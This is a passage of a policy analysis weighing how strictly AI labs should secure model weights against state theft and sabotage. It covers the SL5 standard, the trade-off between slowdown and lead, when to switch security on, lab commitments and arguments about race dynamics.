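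A lab may never get the full protection of strict security. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a security team can't simply announce a new system, because staff would overwhelm the team with requests for exceptions they need to do their work. A lab that grants these exceptions loses some of the protection but is still slowed down somewhat.

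Even a cap on outgoing data depends on other defences. With the cap described earlier, a large model takes 90 days to copy out. If the lab finds intruders after 30 days on average, and is equally likely to find them on any day, about 5% of intrusions last long enough to copy the model. If it takes two years on average, 88% do. RAND observes that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years, so without good monitoring, a cap delays a theft but rarely stops one.

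Finally, the inputs affect one another. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender commits to its defences and the attacker then decides how hard to try. The attacker may not pursue a flaw if the defender is likely to find it first or repair it soon after the break-in. The game concerns software flaws, and no repair can take back a copied file, but the same reasoning applies to the decision to attempt a theft. In a year with a 20% chance of an attempt, SL4 lowers the chance of theft from 16% to 10%. If stronger defences also halved the chance that a state tries, the chance of theft would fall to 5%. A state that wants the weights enough might instead try harder, and at a 30% chance of an attempt, SL4 would lower the chance of theft only to 15%.

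Multiplying averages understates the lead that security saves if security prevents more theft when a theft would do more damage. Suppose that a tense year and a quiet one are equally likely. In the tense year, security lowers the chance of theft by 0.9, and a theft shortens the lead by five months. In the quiet year, the figures are 0.1 and two months. The averages are the same as in the worked case (0.5 and 3.5 months), but the expected saving is 2.35 months instead of 1.75, and the break-even slowdown is 15% instead of 10%. This pattern seems likely, because a model that can do AI research is both more tempting to steal and more useful to a thief.

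A shortage of chips has the opposite effect, because it lengthens a rival's lag and also makes the gain from a theft harder to keep. If the jump is equally likely to be ten months with a fifth retained or four months with four fifths retained, the averages again match the worked case, but the expected saving falls to 1.3 months and the break-even slowdown to 7%. A long lead over a rival with few chips therefore justifies less protection than its length suggests.

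## Deciding when to tighten security, and with whom

Strict security becomes more valuable as models take over AI research, because a thief then gets faster progress as well as a better model. A lab would therefore prefer to work openly for now and lock down shortly before that happens, but much of what a lockdown requires takes years to build.

### Preparing and switching on

Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first version of the SL5 Standard to tasks a lab can't complete at short notice, such as constructing facilities, buying suitable hardware and building an organisation that can run them. Chip makers need years to develop security features, and a customer can influence a chip only while the maker is still designing it. Dean forecasts that going from SL3 to SL5 would take 12 months, assuming a top-priority effort with government backing. Stein-Perlman expects at least a couple of years.

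Labs may need isolated networks before they can build them. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. If both judgments are right, such models could exist for a few months to more than a year before a network that can adequately protect them. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, likewise thinks that on the present path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The institute runs the group that wrote the SL5 standard, so it has a reason to stress the urgency.

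A lab can prepare strict security measures before it imposes them. It can build secure rooms, agree on chip features with suppliers, vet staff and test new tools while most researchers carry on as before. This takes money and security engineers' time, but research slows little until the measures take effect.

This work is easily postponed, as Anthropic's preparations show. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company planned to finish an inventory of the components for an extremely secure research environment, and a first analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May 2026. It moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could work on ordinary security upgrades, which it expected to do more good. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It had done little work on the matching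 physical controls and gave no figure for the reduction in productivity.

### Choosing the moment

A lab that has prepared for strict security must still weigh switching it on too early against switching it on too late. Suppose the lab loses *a* months of lead for each month it is early and *b* months for each month it is late. It should start switching once the chance that the critical model arrives before the switch is complete exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*).

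The inputs used so far give rough values for *a* and *b*. Before the critical model exists, if there is a 20% yearly chance that a state makes a top-priority attempt and 3.5 months of lead are at stake, SL5 saves about 0.04 months of lead for every month it is in force. Once the model exists, if a state is certain to try within the year and five months are at stake because the stolen copy also speeds up its research, SL5 saves about 0.31 months for every month in force.

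| Slowdown | Lead lost per month too early | Lead lost per month too late | Chance at which to start switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 months | 0.21 months | 21% |
| 15% | 0.11 months | 0.16 months | 40% |
| 20% | 0.16 months | 0.11 months | 58% |

A prepared lab that needs six months to switch on strict security, and expects it to slow work by 15%, would start when it sees about a 40% chance of the critical model arriving within six months. An unprepared lab needs perhaps two years, so it would have to apply the same rule to events two years away, on which forecasts differ widely. Preparation therefore lets a lab decide later and with better evidence.

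The rule also assumes that the lab recognises the critical model when it arrives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research, which the company considers met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that probably relate to automation. Since July 2026 Anthropic has not counted cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. That exclusion makes sense for spotting runaway self-improvement, but a thief could still use such a model to speed up its own research, so a lab that waited for this threshold might tighten security too late. A better trigger for security is how much a model speeds up the lab's own researchers, which the lab can test before the overall pace changes.

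### Tightening alone or together

Suppose the leading American lab is 2.5 months ahead of its nearest American competitor and 8.5 months ahead of China, and strict security slows research by 15%. If only the leader tightens security, its lead over the competitor shrinks to 0.7 months after a year. A Chinese intelligence service that can't get into the leader's network may turn to the competitor's. The competitor's model is 2.5 months less advanced, so stealing it would move China forward by 4.5 months, compared with seven for the leader's.

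| After one year | Leader tightens alone | Both tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's lead over the American competitor | 0.7 months | 2.5 months |
| Lead over China lost to the slowdown | 0.9 to 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| Jump denied to a Chinese thief | 2.5 months | 7 months |

The second row assumes that half of Chinese developers' speed comes from American results. If the leader slows down alone, those developers can still learn from the competitor, so the leader loses more of its lead over them than if both slowed down.

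Stein-Perlman thinks strong security requires coordination because of this competitive loss, even though labs have no good way to show one another how secure they are. He allows one possible exception, which is that a lab that tightened security alone might become the government's preferred partner. Governments could strengthen that incentive. In her conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to labs that reach a given security level. She thinks SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together anyway, because private companies can't match some government capabilities.

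Brundage's proposal requires less of the labs. Companies and governments would share security research, which would lower the slowdown for everyone without any lab having to trust a competitor's promise. A lab also has a selfish reason to share, since a thief who fails at one lab can try the next. If shared designs reduced the slowdown from 15% to 10% at every American lab, their leads over one another would stay the same and each would keep about 0.3 months more of its lead over China per year.

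Some of this sharing has begun. The SL5 Task Force plans to prototype security measures for whole chip clusters and to do joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the US defence research agency. It thanks OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Google DeepMind's head of security until recently, among others, for contributing to the standard, though this doesn't mean that they or their employers endorse it.

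### What the labs have promised

Most published safety policies tie stricter security to more dangerous capabilities, and RAND's work on securing weights strongly influenced them, according to the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explains that the company then dropped this promise and made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had.

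Anthropic's policy lists what it will do on its own separately from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For models that automate AI research, it recommends that all developers guard against thieves backed by leading states, with security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND's scale calls for SL5 against those states' top-priority operations, so even the recommendation falls one level short. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research projects, close monitoring of its internal development and a list of security improvements, a strong majority of which it aims to complete by July 2027.

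Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections. Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information to know whether either case applies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that almost no meaningful commitments remained about releasing models. The policy does bind Anthropic to keep its existing security protections, but the stricter measures are goals it can revise.

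In the versions that Stein-Perlman examined, the other leading labs' policies were also conditional or vague. Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 once research proceeded largely without people, but said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. OpenAI's "High" standard seemed to him equivalent to SL2 or slightly better, and the company had not yet defined its "Critical" standard. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Both companies may have changed their frameworks since.

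Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that on 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised the Trump administration that they would adopt internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems they should not touch. Neither this report nor NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) mentions the theft of weights. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply.

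None of these documents commits a lab to SL5. The accord could still help, because an outside auditor who also checked weight security would give competitors the evidence that Stein-Perlman says they lack. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add this check at those meetings.

### How much to lock down

The SL5 Standard lets each lab decide which models are dangerous enough to need full protection, so the lab can keep selling the rest. Thiergart has asked whether a lab could still run models at all under SL5, so applying it to every model might end the business. Losing sales matters less as a lab approaches automated research, because more of a model's value then comes from the lab's own use of it. Older models also need less protection, since rivals and open developers match them within months.

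If a lab locks down every model, it doesn't have to judge which ones are dangerous. It can get that judgement wrong by underestimating a model, or by training a smaller, unprotected model on the outputs of a protected one, which can pass on some of its abilities. But securing the weights doesn't control everyone who uses the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. A lab that protects only its best models has fewer partners with such access to check.

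Protecting ideas as well as weights would deny a rival the means to improve a stolen model and make sabotage harder to plan. But Thiergart thinks government-style compartments would be prohibitively expensive for AI labs. A compromise is to restrict access to a few particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic, for example, used to share the complete versions of its risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has only been required to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some information might need tighter compartments as the company grows.

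A lab should decide in advance what would make it change course.

| Choice | Sign that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Protect only the most capable models | An unprotected model turns out to speed up research far more than tests had suggested |
| Protect every model | Free models match the older ones while the lab still guards them |
| Protect weights only | Rivals use the lab's unpublished methods within weeks |
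| Protect ideas too | Researchers leave for competitors, or teams repeat one another's failures |
| Tighten now | Tests show a larger slowdown than the lab assumed, and a critical model still seems years away |
| Wait for a threshold | A rehearsal of the switch takes much longer than six months, or the lab finds intruders near its weights |

These signs can mislead, because a rival may discover an unpublished method independently, and a lab that finds no intruders may have poor monitoring. Rehearsing the switch to tighter security gives the clearest answer, and a lab can try it with one team first.

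### Benefits that months of lead leave out

Security also keeps models away from criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Weight security at SL3 or SL4 should stop most of these actors from stealing a model, so a lab can get much of this benefit without the slowdown of SL5. This protection stays useful even if a state steals the model, because a state has its own reasons not to give it to terrorists.

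The protection is temporary because open-weight models trail by only six to seven months in hacking ability. Theft may also not be the main way people get an unguarded model. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through stolen weights. The argument is plausible, but it also helped justify dropping sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop.

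Sabotage can hurt even a lab that has no lead. Thiergart expects rivals to have much more reason to sabotage one another as they near automated research, because a lab that loses a few weeks at that point might never catch up. A calculation based on theft misses this loss, which can also be counted in months. Suppose a lab faces a 20% yearly chance of sabotage that would set it back three months, and strict security halves that chance. Security then saves the lab another 0.3 months a year on average, so the lab could accept a slowdown 2.5 percentage points higher.

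Caps on outgoing data don't protect against sabotage. An attacker can plant corrupted training data, and a lab can't easily restrict incoming data because training needs so much of it. Other defences may barely slow research. For example, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would reveal whether someone had secretly replaced the model.

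A secure lead also gives a lab more time for safety work. If a rival can steal each new model immediately, a lab that pauses to test a model risks falling behind. But the time available is limited by the lab's lead over its closest competitor, usually another American lab. Security against China does not lengthen that lead, so the lab would still need its American competitors to slow down with it. Strict security probably also slows safety research more than other research, which offsets part of the time gained.

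### The objection that security sharpens the race

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. One way to avoid this is for states to deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that such deterrence requires security strong enough to keep criminals out but weak enough for rival states to watch each other's progress and interfere with it. A lab that reached SL5 would keep rival states out too, which would remove the deterrent. A Chinese government that could neither see nor slow the American project might race harder, or attack the datacentres by other means.

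The objection is stronger against SL5 than against SL3 or SL4, which leave a determined state some chance of getting in. But deterrence by sabotage is dangerous too, which weakens the objection. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both for a race led by the US government and for a standoff built on sabotage. Weak security can also intensify a race, because a leader that expects its models to be stolen has a strong reason to build the next one faster.

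Barnett and Scher prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, and their research questions for it include how to secure weights and algorithmic secrets. Anthropic's policy includes the related idea that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Between the United States and China, such a regime would require checks that show each side what the other is building without revealing anything that could be copied. Barnett and Scher still list how to move from mutual sabotage to a verified agreement as an open question.
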